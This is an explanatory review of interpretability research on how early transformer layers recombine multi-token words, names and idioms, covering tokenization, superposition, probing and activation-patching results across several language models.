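# How early transformer layers represent n-grams and multi-token words across many neurons

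## Why must a language model put words back together?

In detokenization, the early layers of a language model combine neighbouring fragments of text into a representation of the word, name or phrase they form. This is necessary because a separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and many of its cuts have nothing to do with meaning. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the name to Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who in 2022 found neurons that respond to "Libertarian", a word their tokenizer had cut into "Libert" and "arian".

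How models represent these units bears on whether neural networks use superposition, which means representing more features than there are neurons or dimensions to hold them. A language model has far fewer neurons than there are token sequences it might usefully recognise. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reported that small groups of neurons pick out compound words such as "social security", although each neuron in the group also responds to many unrelated phrases. The paper described this as the first example of neurons in superposition in a real language model. Researchers still dispute whether words, names and phrases that span several tokens give clear evidence of superposition in a trained model.

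### How a tokenizer cuts text

The most widely used method for splitting text into pieces is byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters, repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text, and stops when the vocabulary, the list of pieces, reaches a chosen size. This keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which might become "un", "h" and "appiness".

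The pieces need not be recognisable parts of the word. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, point out that the tokenizer of Llama-2-7b, a Meta model with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens, but "hawaii" into four. Spaces matter too, because many tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word. In the tokenizer that Gurnee and colleagues discuss, "Harvard" is a single token after a space, but becomes "Har" and "vard" without one, for instance straight after an opening bracket.

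The tokenizer leaves both words in "social security" whole, but the pair has a meaning that neither word has alone.

In all these cases the model starts without the meaning of the whole unit. It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, that is the same wherever the token occurs. "Security" starts with the same vector after "social" as after "national", and the model has to compute the difference in meaning. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, show what can happen when that computation fails. They split "advanced" in two ways and gave each version to Llama2-7B. After "ad" and "vanced", the model's predictions for the next token nearly matched those after the intact word, with continuations such as "technology". After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had begun a new word such as "draft" or "diet".

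At each position, models of this kind can use only the current token and the ones before it, so they usually form a representation of a multi-token word or name at its last token. Feucht and colleagues note that "Space" might lead to "Space Needle", "Space Jam" or "Space Station". The model cannot attach facts about a tower in Seattle to "Space" before it reads "Needle". Sometimes the earlier tokens are enough, as when "The", "E" and "iff" leave little possible besides the Eiffel Tower.

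### What a transformer layer does

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a stack of layers that pass information through a running sum. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that starts as the token's embedding. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so the stream at any layer equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

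A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: an attention head reads from the stream at one token and writes to the stream at a later one. It can, for instance, carry the information that the previous token was "social" to the position of "security". The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time and has no access to the neighbouring ones. It consists of thousands of neurons. If *h* is the stream at some position, the activation *a* of one neuron is

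*a* = σ(*w* · γ(*h*) + *b*)

Here γ rescales the stream to a standard size, *w* is the neuron's list of input weights, and *b* is the bias, a constant. The nonlinearity σ lets large positive values through and turns negative ones into zero or near zero. The neuron then adds *a* × *v* to the stream, where *a* is its activation and *v* is its output vector. The MLP's total contribution is the sum of what its neurons add, plus a constant vector.

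Gurnee and colleagues describe how a neuron could compute a logical AND, which it needs to do to recognize a two-token unit. Let *x* be 1 if the previous token is "social" and 0 otherwise, and let *y* be 1 if the current token is "security" and 0 otherwise. Suppose the neuron computes ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1), where ReLU is a nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero. "Social worker" gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and "national security" gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Only "social security" gives 1. However, a real neuron has weights on hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the weights that pick out this pair may pick out many others too.

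Gurnee and colleagues use "neuron" only for these hidden units, measured just after the nonlinearity. The nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, which makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with single neurons. The coordinates of the residual stream are not favored in this way. Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021 that rotating the stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

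### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "the text is in French" or "the last two tokens are 'social security'". Researchers have no agreed definition, but they usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space, with the activation vector extending further in that direction when the feature is stronger. It would be convenient if every feature had its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) illustrates this ideal with an image classifier in which each neuron would fire for only one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve.

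Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated features. A distributed representation is a feature carried by a combination of neurons rather than a single one.

Neurons can be polysemantic, and features can be spread over several neurons, without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a rotation. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and represents two features, the phrases "social security" and "prime factors". If each phrase has its own neuron, "social security" produces the activations (1, 0) and "prime factors" produces (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees changes these to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron is now polysemantic, since both phrases change its value, and each feature is spread over both neurons. But the two directions are still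 at right angles, so the strength of each feature can be recovered exactly, without interference from the other. Adding the two activations and multiplying by 0.71 gives the strength of "social security". Subtracting the first activation from the second and multiplying by 0.71 gives the strength of "prime factors".

With a third phrase, such as "blood pressure", the directions can no longer all be at right angles in two dimensions. If they are evenly spaced, they lie 120 degrees apart, and the dot product of any two is −½. When one phrase is present, a readout along its own direction gives 1, and a readout along each of the other two gives −½. A ReLU removes the negative values, so the layer can represent three phrases with two neurons if only one phrase occurs at a time. If all three occurred at equal strength, their vectors would sum to zero, and no decoder could distinguish that input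 from an empty one. Such errors, which arise when features share neurons or directions, are called interference.

Shi and colleagues adopt a definition of superposition with two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder must recover every feature's value to within a stated tolerance. They divide the number of features the decoder can recover by the number of dimensions. A ratio above 1 means the layer holds more usable features than dimensions. The ratio depends on the decoder, because a nonlinear decoder can recover features that linear decoders cannot separate.

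Superposition can occur in the residual stream, where it stores features that an earlier layer has already computed. MLP neurons use a more demanding form, computational superposition, in which the layer computes more features than it has neurons. Detecting a phrase from its tokens is a computation, so the dispute over multi-token units is mostly about computational superposition. Gurnee and colleagues concede that researchers do not fully understand how the nonlinearity adds interference in this case.

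One neuron can demonstrate polysemanticity and one feature can demonstrate a distributed representation, but superposition is a claim about a whole layer. Gurnee and colleagues write that demonstrating it conclusively requires identifying more features than neurons. If features outnumber neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature, by the pigeonhole principle that *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) invokes. But neurons that respond to several features don't prove that features outnumber neurons, as the rotated pair of phrases shows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also warns against inferring superposition from polysemantic neurons alone. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemanticity as an observation and superposition as one hypothesis to explain it, though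 one that probably accounts for a substantial part of what researchers see.

"Distributed" is also ambiguous between composition and superposition, which Olah (2023) illustrates with coloured shapes in *Distributed Representations*. To represent every combination of four colours and four shapes, a layer could use 16 neurons, one for each coloured shape. It could instead use eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, so that "red circle" activates two of them. Olah calls this composition. The red circle is distributed over two neurons, but each neuron has a single clear meaning. Four neurons could also label all 16 objects with a binary code, which would be the most extreme form of superposition. The same options exist for text. For example, a layer with one feature for "the previous token is 'social'" and another for "the current token is 'security'" can distinguish "social security"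 from every other pair of tokens without a feature for the phrase itself.

### The units that researchers study

Experiments on detokenization use several kinds of unit, and a result for one kind may not hold for another. Busigin and Pinter use only artificially split words, and Kaplan and colleagues use them for part of their study. These words have their own token, but the experimenter splits them anyway, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". The experimenter can then compare the model's vector for the split word with its vector for the intact word. Busigin and Pinter exclude words without their own token because those words don't allow this comparison. However, a tokenizer would not ordinarily produce these artificial splits, so the experiments partly measure how well a model handles unusual input.

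Naturally split words, such as "unhappiness" and "northeastern", appear regularly in a model's input, and the experimenter needs another test of success for them. Each half of a compound such as "social security" or "prime factors" is an ordinary word, so the experimenter can compare the pair with other pairs that share one of its halves. Names such as "Neil Young" or "Michael Jordan" can be tested using facts about the person. If the vector at "Jordan" contains information about basketball only when "Michael" comes before it, the model has combined the two tokens. Feucht and colleagues group names and idioms such as "break a leg" with multi-token words, as units whose meaning does not follow from their tokens.

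Frequent n-grams are the loosest category, because an n-gram is any particular sequence of *n* tokens, whether or not it means anything as a unit. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) recorded which tokens, bigrams (two-token sequences) and trigrams (three-token sequences) activate each neuron. "Of the" is a very common bigram, but it has no meaning beyond that of its parts, so a neuron that detects it may help to predict the next word without putting any word back together.

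### Bigrams and neurons

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion bigrams (50,000 × 50,000). Gurnee and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and these models have far fewer neurons. The smallest has 12,288 neurons in six layers. The largest they tested has 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons in 32 layers. Even if every neuron in that model did nothing but detect bigrams, there would be about 4,800 possible bigrams per neuron. In GPT-3, which has roughly five million neurons, there would still be about 500 per neuron.

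These figures rule out a separate neuron for every possible bigram. They do not establish superposition, because most possible bigrams are nonsense that hardly ever occurs, and vocabulary size does not determine how many bigrams a layer actually represents. Gurnee and colleagues think it evident that useful features outnumber neurons, and suggest that GPT-3 has information about more people than it has neurons. This is plausible, but they did not count the people. Voita and colleagues, who studied Meta's OPT models, argue instead that the shallow patterns in early layers are few enough to enumerate, so a large model can dedicate neurons to some of them. To settle the matter, an experiment would have to show that a layer computes more n-grams and multi-token words than it has neurons, which is a stronger result than finding neurons that respond to many phrases.

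## Where in the model does a representation of the whole word appear?

The whole-word representation at a word's last token usually forms within roughly the first third of the model's layers. The exact layer depends on the model, the kind of unit and how the representation is measured. Busigin and Pinter tested twelve models on artificially split words and found that the models combine the pieces mostly in the first 6–30% of layers.

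### Decoding words from their last token

Kaplan and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and repeated several of them on Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B. To test first whether the model's vectors differ between words and nonwords, they took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words. Each token kept its usual position, so "ing" still came last. At each layer, a classifier labelled the last token's vector as word or nonword based on its four nearest neighbours among labelled examples. Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% in layer 13.

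The classifier might only be detecting common sequences of tokens. To check this, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last token of words with three or more tokens. Those tokens also often follow the ones before them, but accuracy reached only 61%. This control is useful but imperfect, because the model has also received less of the word by that point. The classifier labelled the rare word "Unitarianism" as gibberish and the nonword "nonwith" as a word, and it could make these mistakes whether it was detecting whole words or common token sequences.

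The next experiment tested whether the vector identifies the particular word. Kaplan and colleagues took single-token words from Wikipedia text, split them at random into two to five tokens, and gave them to the model after the 100 tokens that preceded them in the text. They then compared the vector at the last token with the input embedding of every token in the vocabulary. This is a variant of the logit lens, a method that translates internal vectors into tokens. At layer 15, the intact word had the closest embedding in more than 80% of cases, and 93.2% of the words were recoverable from at least one layer. When a typo caused the split, about 40% of the words were recoverable at the best layer and 66% from at least one layer.

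Kaplan and colleagues studied natural multi-token words, which have no embedding of their own, using Patchscopes, a technique that inserts a vector from one run into a different prompt and has the model generate text from it. They prompted the model to repeat a word twice, replacing the word with the vector from its last token. With vectors from layers 5–7, Llama2-7B generated all the tokens of the original word 64% of the time. For 77.4% of the words, it did so with a vector from at least one layer.

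The two experiments peak at different depths, but this doesn't show that natural words form earlier than artificially split ones, because the experiments use different tests. The logit lens requires the vector to lie closest to one particular embedding, whereas Patchscopes requires only that the model can reproduce the word from it. If Patchscopes fails, the model may have no representation of the word, or it may have one that the repetition prompt cannot use.

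Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model's MLP layers store an "inner lexicon" larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. To test this, they split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", found the MLP outputs that decoded to the intact word, and removed them. These outputs came from about 5% of the layers, or one or two out of 32. Removing them cut the share of words recovered at the last token from 85% to 18%, while removing random MLP outputs had almost no effect. The test is partly circular, because they used the same decoding method to choose the outputs and to measure the effect of removing them.

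A second experiment avoids the problem by scoring the model's answers. With country names split in two, Llama2-7B named the right capital 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 74% when Kaplan and colleagues removed random MLP outputs, and to 41% when they removed those that decoded to the country's name. They call the lexicon "soft" because several vectors may combine to form one word and the model may store a word in more than one layer.

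The vectors can also replace the separate tokens of the words they came from. Kaplan and colleagues used the decoded vectors to give multi-token words their own vocabulary entries, and trained two matrices to adjust these entries while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On Wikipedia text, the model then predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% with the original vocabulary. With entries made by averaging the embeddings of a word's tokens, accuracy was 47.3%. In Arabic, where words split into more tokens, the averaged entries reduced accuracy from 53.5% to 21.1%, while the decoded entries reduced it only to 53.2%. The method leaves out any word that Patchscopes never recovered, so these results apply to words that the model already combines well. Accuracy at predicting the added words still fell from 32.2% to 28.4% on the English text.

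### Token erasure

As information about the whole word becomes available, information about its separate tokens becomes harder to extract. Feucht and colleagues measured this in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors. Each probe used the residual stream at one position and layer to predict the current token, the next token, or one of the previous three tokens. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens of general text and tested them on the names in factual prompts that the model completed correctly.

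At the last token of a name, the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for instance, accuracy fell for both "Star" and "Wars". The drop was much smaller at the first and middle tokens of names, and absent at tokens outside them. Feucht and colleagues found the same pattern at the ends of about 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia. They call this drop erasure and interpret it as a trace of the process that combines the tokens.

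They then turned the pattern into a score for any sequence of *n* tokens. Let *p* be the position of its first token and *q* that of its last. For a position *t* and an offset *i*, let δ(*t*, *i*) be the fall, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that the probes at position *t* give to the correct token at position *t* + *i*. The erasure score is

ψ = [δ(*q*, 0) + Σ *s*(*t*, *i*) · δ(*t*, *i*)] / (1 + 2*n*)

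The sum covers every position *t* in the sequence and the offsets *i* = −1 and −2. The sign *s* is +1 if the token at *t* + *i* is inside the sequence, and −1 if it is before the start. A sequence therefore scores highly if its own tokens become hard to recover while the tokens before it remain recoverable. Dividing by the number of terms makes scores comparable across sequences of different lengths.

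The tokenizer splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary". If information about "Cal" and "g" fades at "ary", the full word's score rises, but the score of the shorter sequence "g", "ary" falls because "Cal" lies outside it. To divide up a document, Feucht and colleagues scored every possible sequence, accepted the one with the highest score, and continued down the list, skipping any that overlapped with one they had already accepted.

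Erasure is clear on average, but the score detects individual units poorly. Applied to Llama-2-7b on 500 Wikipedia articles, it extracted about 1,800 sequences that occurred more than once. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or named entities, but they covered only 1.6% of the articles' multi-token words and 1.6% of their named entities. The sequences include "North Dakota" and "Mediterranean", but also the fragment "enn State". For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of about 900 sequences were multi-token words or entities. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this model combines longer expressions, such as "by per capita income", because its vocabulary is larger, at 128,000 tokens. They also note that nobody has a list of the units a model uses, so an unexpected sequence could be a discovery or an error.

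The word "erasure" may also overstate how much information is lost. Patchscopes recovered the full spelling of most multi-token words from the same model's vectors at layers 5–7, well within the range where the probes fail. The two results are compatible if the stream changes from a record of separate tokens to a representation of the word. A linear probe trained on all kinds of text may be unable to extract the previous token from that representation, even though the model can still write the word out.

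### Names and idioms

Names are part of a model's ordinary input, unlike artificially split words. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) took names from a collection of labelled news text and tried to regenerate each one from the vector at its last token. They tested models from the Pythia family and Microsoft's Phi family. To make the model output the name, they trained a single vector per layer and used it in place of a written prompt.

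The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly, and the middle layers gave the best results. As a control, Morand and colleagues trained new vectors to regenerate random three-token sequences, and the best model reproduced only 9% of them. The last token's vector therefore carries far more information about a name than about an arbitrary sequence of tokens. A name's frequency in a large body of training text mattered more than its length in tokens. About 13% of the names were single tokens, so the rate for multi-token names is probably somewhat lower than 65%.

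The success rate rose to 93% when the model could also use the sentence that contained the name. Morand and colleagues infer that the last token does not, in general, hold the entire name, which challenges a common assumption in research on factual recall. But a vector could identify a person or place without containing the exact spelling, and the model can copy the spelling from the sentence. The scoring was also strict, counting "New York City" as a failure if the text had "NYC".

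Idioms can show whether the model represents a phrase's new meaning as well as its spelling. Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, gave Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, the sentences "That was a piece of cake" and "That was easy", and measured how similar the vectors at their last tokens were. By layer 4 the cosine similarity was about 0.6. Variants such as "a slice of cake" stayed below about 0.45. Gomes then replaced signals passing between tokens with those from the variants. For this idiom, the important signals all passed in layers 0–2, just before the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3–4.

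*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 245 idioms, mainly in the 16-layer Llama3.2-1B. One prompt was "He would kick the bucket because he was so", which "sick" continues figuratively and "angry" literally. Oh and colleagues disabled one attention or MLP block at a time on the idiom's tokens by replacing its output with an average. Disabling attention in layer 1 lowered the total probability of the figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised that of the literal ones by 0.16. From layer 4 onward, disabling a block had little effect. They describe the early step as detokenization. This evidence is stronger than decoding alone because it shows that the early layers' output affects the model's predictions.

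A probe can give quite different results for the same model. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) trained classifiers to separate idiomatic sentences from conventional ones. In Llama-3.2-1B the distinction was weak in the early layers and clear only from the middle onward, whereas in Gemma-3-1B it was clearest at the input and early layers and then declined. These results need not conflict with those of Oh and colleagues, because an early layer can supply the meaning of "kick the bucket" without marking it as an idiom in a way that all idioms share. Consistent with this, Gomes found that attention heads used a different direction for each idiom, with no general "idiom" direction.

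### Do early layers work mainly on nearby text?

If early layers assemble words, they may specialise in nearby text more generally. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team proposed this while studying how models recall facts. It would make sense for a model to combine the pieces of a word before it relates them to distant text.

If early layers use only nearby text, cutting the earlier part of a prompt should make little difference in those layers. To test this, the team recorded the residual stream at a given token in varied prompts, then cut each prompt to its last 5 or 10 tokens and ran the model again. They compared the two vectors at each layer by cosine similarity. They first subtracted the mean vector, because residual streams at all positions share a large common component that would make any two of them look alike.

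With five tokens of context, similarity was much higher in the early layers than later, declining gradually from layer 0 to about layer 10 and then roughly levelling off. But it was below 1 even in the early layers, and ten tokens of context usually did not bring it close to 1, so the team called the specialisation "soft". They also tested whether the early vectors might be similar only because they still consisted mostly of the current token's embedding, by cutting the prompt to that token alone. Similarity was then much lower, even just after layer 0, so the neighbouring tokens were already affecting the vectors at that point.

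After layer 0, with ten tokens of context, similarity varied with the kind of token. It was extremely high for tokens made of letters, a group that includes word fragments but excludes common words. It was lower for common words such as "the" and "of", and much lower for punctuation. The team guessed that the model has to join fragments before it can do much else with them, while it can add distant information to a comma or a full stop immediately. Among their other possible explanations for punctuation was that commas sometimes carry a summary of the preceding clause, which may depend on text more than ten tokens back.

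A commenter objected that the curves for five and ten tokens fell almost in parallel, in the same layers. If the model used close text before more distant text, the ten-token curve should have fallen later. The commenter took this to suggest that close text matters more to the model but is not used first. One of the researchers replied that five and ten tokens are both short distances, usually within one sentence, and that the claim concerned text about 100 tokens back. Parallel curves are consistent with that claim. The commenter answered that the team should then have shown longer cuts, and suggested measuring how far back attention heads draw information. The objection seems right about these curves, since they cannot show in which layers the model starts using text 100 tokens back.

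In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured the share of attention that goes to the preceding 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens. They found a strong bias toward nearby tokens in the early layers, which weakened with depth. They also found a head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B that helps to join the tokens of a word. At the last token of a word such as "refurbishments", this head put most of its attention on the word's first token. These results support local specialisation more directly than the truncated prompts do, although the attention weight on a token does not determine how much its information changes the residual stream.

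Detokenization is the first of four stages that Lad and colleagues propose, based on 16 models from five families. In the second, "feature engineering", the model builds more abstract features. For instance, their probe for whether "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences was most accurate in the middle layers. In the third stage, which starts at about the midpoint, the model converts these features into predictions for the next token, and in the fourth it suppresses the less suitable candidates.

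Part of the evidence for these stages comes from deleting layers or swapping adjacent ones. Models kept 72–95% of their original top-prediction accuracy after most of these changes, but changing the first layer was catastrophic in every model. This is weak evidence about detokenization, however, because Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, without which the rest of the network has no usable information about the current token.

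The idiom experiments are also evidence against a strict division between local and distant processing. Oh and colleagues placed a sentence before the idiom to suggest its figurative meaning, then substituted attention information from a literal context. Predictions changed even when they made the substitution at layer 0. Early layers can evidently use a preceding sentence while they are still combining the words of a phrase.

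### Why decoding does not count neurons

These experiments use either the residual stream or the combined output of a whole component, such as an MLP layer or an attention head, so they don't determine how many neurons contribute to the result. An MLP layer's output is the sum of what its neurons add, and different groups of neurons can produce the same sum. Suppose the vector *u* represents "social security". A single neuron with activation 1 and output vector *u* would add *u* to the residual stream. So would fifty neurons with activation 1 and output vector *u*/50, or a group of neurons with different output vectors, if everything except *u* cancelled out in the sum. A probe, the logit lens and Patchscopes would give identical results in all three cases. Attention heads could also supply part of *u* without using any neurons.

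To find out whether one neuron or many detect "social security", and whether those neurons also respond to unrelated phrases, researchers have to record the activations of individual neurons. The number of words that a method can decode doesn't answer these questions. Llama2-7B has about 32,000 token embeddings in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. But this crowding concerns storage in the stream, and it exists before any MLP neuron has computed anything.

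## How do attention and MLP layers build the word?

Attention heads bring information from a word's earlier tokens to its last token, where an MLP layer combines it with the information already there to form a representation of the whole word. In Llama2-7B, both steps happen mainly in layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0) for two-token words. Busigin and Pinter located the steps by copying activations between runs of the model. A separate analysis of GPT-2's weights shows how an attention head can pick out the right earlier token.

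### How attention finds the earlier token

An attention head scores each position up to the current one by taking the dot product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from the position being scored. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to compute a weighted sum of value vectors, one from each position. To help join "sap" and "iens", a head at "iens" has to give "sap" a high score.

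In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues derived such preferences for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model, from its weights alone. They could do this for the first layer because its input is simply a token embedding *e* plus a position embedding *p*, a vector that the model learns for each position in the text. The score that a head at position *i* gives to position *j* is

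*s*(*i*, *j*) = (*e*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ) *W* (*e*ⱼ + *p*ⱼ)ᵀ / (σᵢσⱼ) + *b* (*e*ⱼ + *p*ⱼ)ᵀ / σⱼ

Here *W* combines the head's query and key weights, *b* comes from its bias, and σ is the scale by which the model normalises each vector. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms. One depends on the content of both tokens, two depend only on position, and the other three mix content and position or depend on the earlier token alone.

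The term for the two tokens shows which pairs a head scores highly. For "iens", head 7 scores "sap" highest of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and "Al" second, which would form "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top three are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Kamoda and colleagues compared these scores with bigram counts from web text, using AUROC, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 averaged 0.88, while head 1 averaged only 0.40 because it gives high scores to copies of the current token.

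Together, the two position terms concentrate attention on the last few tokens, although one rises steadily towards the current position and the other rises and falls in waves. Head 7 showed a similar pattern on real text. The head thus favours nearby tokens that are likely partners. The analysis does not explain how the model avoids joining words that are already whole, and it cannot show whether later layers use what the head collects.

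Heads of this kind matter in Llama 2 as well. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) measured how much each head in the 7B model contributed to the residual stream on 1,000 sentences. Heads that draw mostly on the previous token were nearly always the most important in their layers. Ferrando and Voita also found "subword merging heads" in the lower layers, which pass information from earlier pieces of a word to later ones. Consistent with this, Kaplan and colleagues found that attention from the second token of a word to the first is high in the first two or three layers and then falls by up to 90%.

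### Pairs of split words

High attention or a large contribution does not prove that a head helps build the word. Busigin and Pinter tested directly whether heads help. They split 8,933 English words that Llama2-7B's tokenizer keeps whole and measured how well the model recovered each one. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last token of the split word and that at the intact word, in layer 30 of 32.

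Canonicity tracks the model's behaviour fairly well. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. A split word could still have a usable representation that differs from the intact word's, which would lower its canonicity.

Busigin and Pinter then paired successful splits with failed ones that shared a token:

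- "po" + "or" has a canonicity of 0.91, while "err" + "or" has 0.48. The last token is the same, so the difference must come from what attention brings over from the first token.
- "fo" + "lder" has a canonicity of 0.94, while "fo" + "od" has 0.51. The first token is the same, so attention has the same information to bring over, and the difference must come from how the model processes the last token.

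They built more than 6,000 pairs of each type. In each pair they used activation patching, which means copying an internal activation from one run into another. For example, they copied one component's output from the "poor" run into the "error" run, let the model finish, and measured how similar the result was to the intact word "poor". If *c* is this similarity, the score is

(*c*_patched − *c*_failed) / (*c*_successful − *c*_failed)

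A score of 0% means the patch had no effect, and 100% means the "error" run ended up as close to "poor" as the successful split. *c* averaged about 0.43 for failed splits and 0.95 for successful ones, so a score of 50% corresponds to a similarity of about 0.69.

Because all these words also exist as single tokens, the results may not hold for the rare words, technical terms and names that a tokenizer normally splits.

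### What attention contributes

When the first token differed, as in "poor" and "error", copying the output of layer 1 attention at the last token closed 53% of the gap. No other single component had a larger effect at any layer. The patch also raised the share of pairs in which the model's top prediction matched the one for the intact source word from 3.5% to 27.6%, compared with 60.4% for the successful split itself. Copying the attention output from an unrelated word raised the share only to 3.9%.

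Attention also moves information between whole words, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the patch on ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". Because these sequences have no single-token version, the researchers measured similarity to the source run's own vector in layer 30 for both the word pairs and the split words. The patch closed 6.2% of the gap for the word pairs and 50.8% for the split words. Layer 1 attention evidently matters much more when the pieces have to form a unit, but the comparison doesn't cover compounds such as "social security".

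Three attention heads accounted for most of the effect. Head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap and heads 24 and 28 as a pair closed 7%, but all three together closed 39%. The effect came from the values that the heads collected at the first token. Changing how they distributed their attention made almost no difference.

The attention heads' output only weakly resembled the embedding of the intact word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. This is still above chance, since two random directions in Llama2-7B's 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative. The similarity predicted moderately well whether the word would form, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

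### What the MLP contributes

When two words shared a first token, as in "folder" and "food", the attention outputs of the two runs were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. Copying the attention output from one run into the other closed 1% of the gap, while copying the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention supplies information about the earlier token and that the MLP combines it with the current one.

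The 53% figure is weaker evidence of combination than it seems, because the last tokens differ in these pairs. An MLP output that described only "lder" could also push the "food" run towards "folder", since "fo" is already in place for later layers to use. Copying the MLP output from a different word ending in "lder" would test this. The pairs with a shared last token provide some evidence of combination, because their MLP outputs can differ only through information from the first token. Copying the output in those pairs closed at most 28% of the gap, at layer 2.

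Removing the layer 1 MLP's output at the last token lowered average canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing the layer 0 MLP's output had a similar effect, while removing any one MLP output after layer 3 left canonicity above 0.93. The early MLPs clearly matter, but no single MLP builds the word alone, since canonicity without the layer 1 MLP was still above 0.65, the average for the worst fifth of splits.

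### Words of more than two tokens

Longer words take more layers, but not in proportion to their length. Busigin and Pinter used pairs of words that differ only in their first token, such as "ant", "ic", "ipa", "tion" and "part", "ic", "ipa", "tion". They copied the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. The patch closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words, layer 5 for three-token words and layer 6 for six-token words. When only the middle token of a three-token word differed, layer 3 was enough, so the distance from the differing token to the last one also matters.

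The middle tokens pass information from the first token to the last. Busigin and Pinter showed this by copying activations at the middle positions from the failed run into the successful run. The tokens at those positions are identical in the two words, so any damage at the last token must come from information that the middle positions had picked up from the first token. Each position mattered for a window of two or three layers, and the window was about one layer deeper for each successive token.

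Corrupting all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. In the five-token words, the joint drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from corrupting each position separately, so the positions can evidently substitute for one another to some extent. Most of the canonicity survived, so some information probably also travels directly to the last token. Lad and colleagues found a head in Pythia 2.8B that attends from the last token of a word to its first, and such a head could carry it.

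### Positional encoding and depth

Busigin and Pinter found both steps in all twelve models they tested, but the number of layers involved varied with positional encoding, which is how a model represents token order. GPT-2 and similar models add a learned vector for each absolute position. Llama 2 and many others use rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on position, so their dot product reflects the distance between two tokens. ALiBi, a third method, lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

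The table gives the first layer at which copying the residual stream at the last token closed at least 80% of the gap.

| Positional encoding | Models | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J 6B, Pythia 410M, 1B and 6.9B, Llama2-7B, Gemma-2-2B | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM-7B1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | OPT 1.3B and 6.7B, GPT-Neo 1.3B, GPT-2 Large and XL | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

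The rotary and learned-position groups overlapped in size, depth, tokenizer and training data, but no two models differ only in positional encoding. GPT-J 6B reached 80% at layer 1 and GPT-Neo 1.3B at layer 5. They share a tokenizer and a training set, but GPT-J has more than four times as many parameters. The division between the groups also applies to the number of layers needed to reach 80%, not to the fraction of the model's depth. For two-token words, GPT-2 XL reached 80% at layer 7 of 48, which is proportionally earlier than Pythia 1B at layer 3 of 16.

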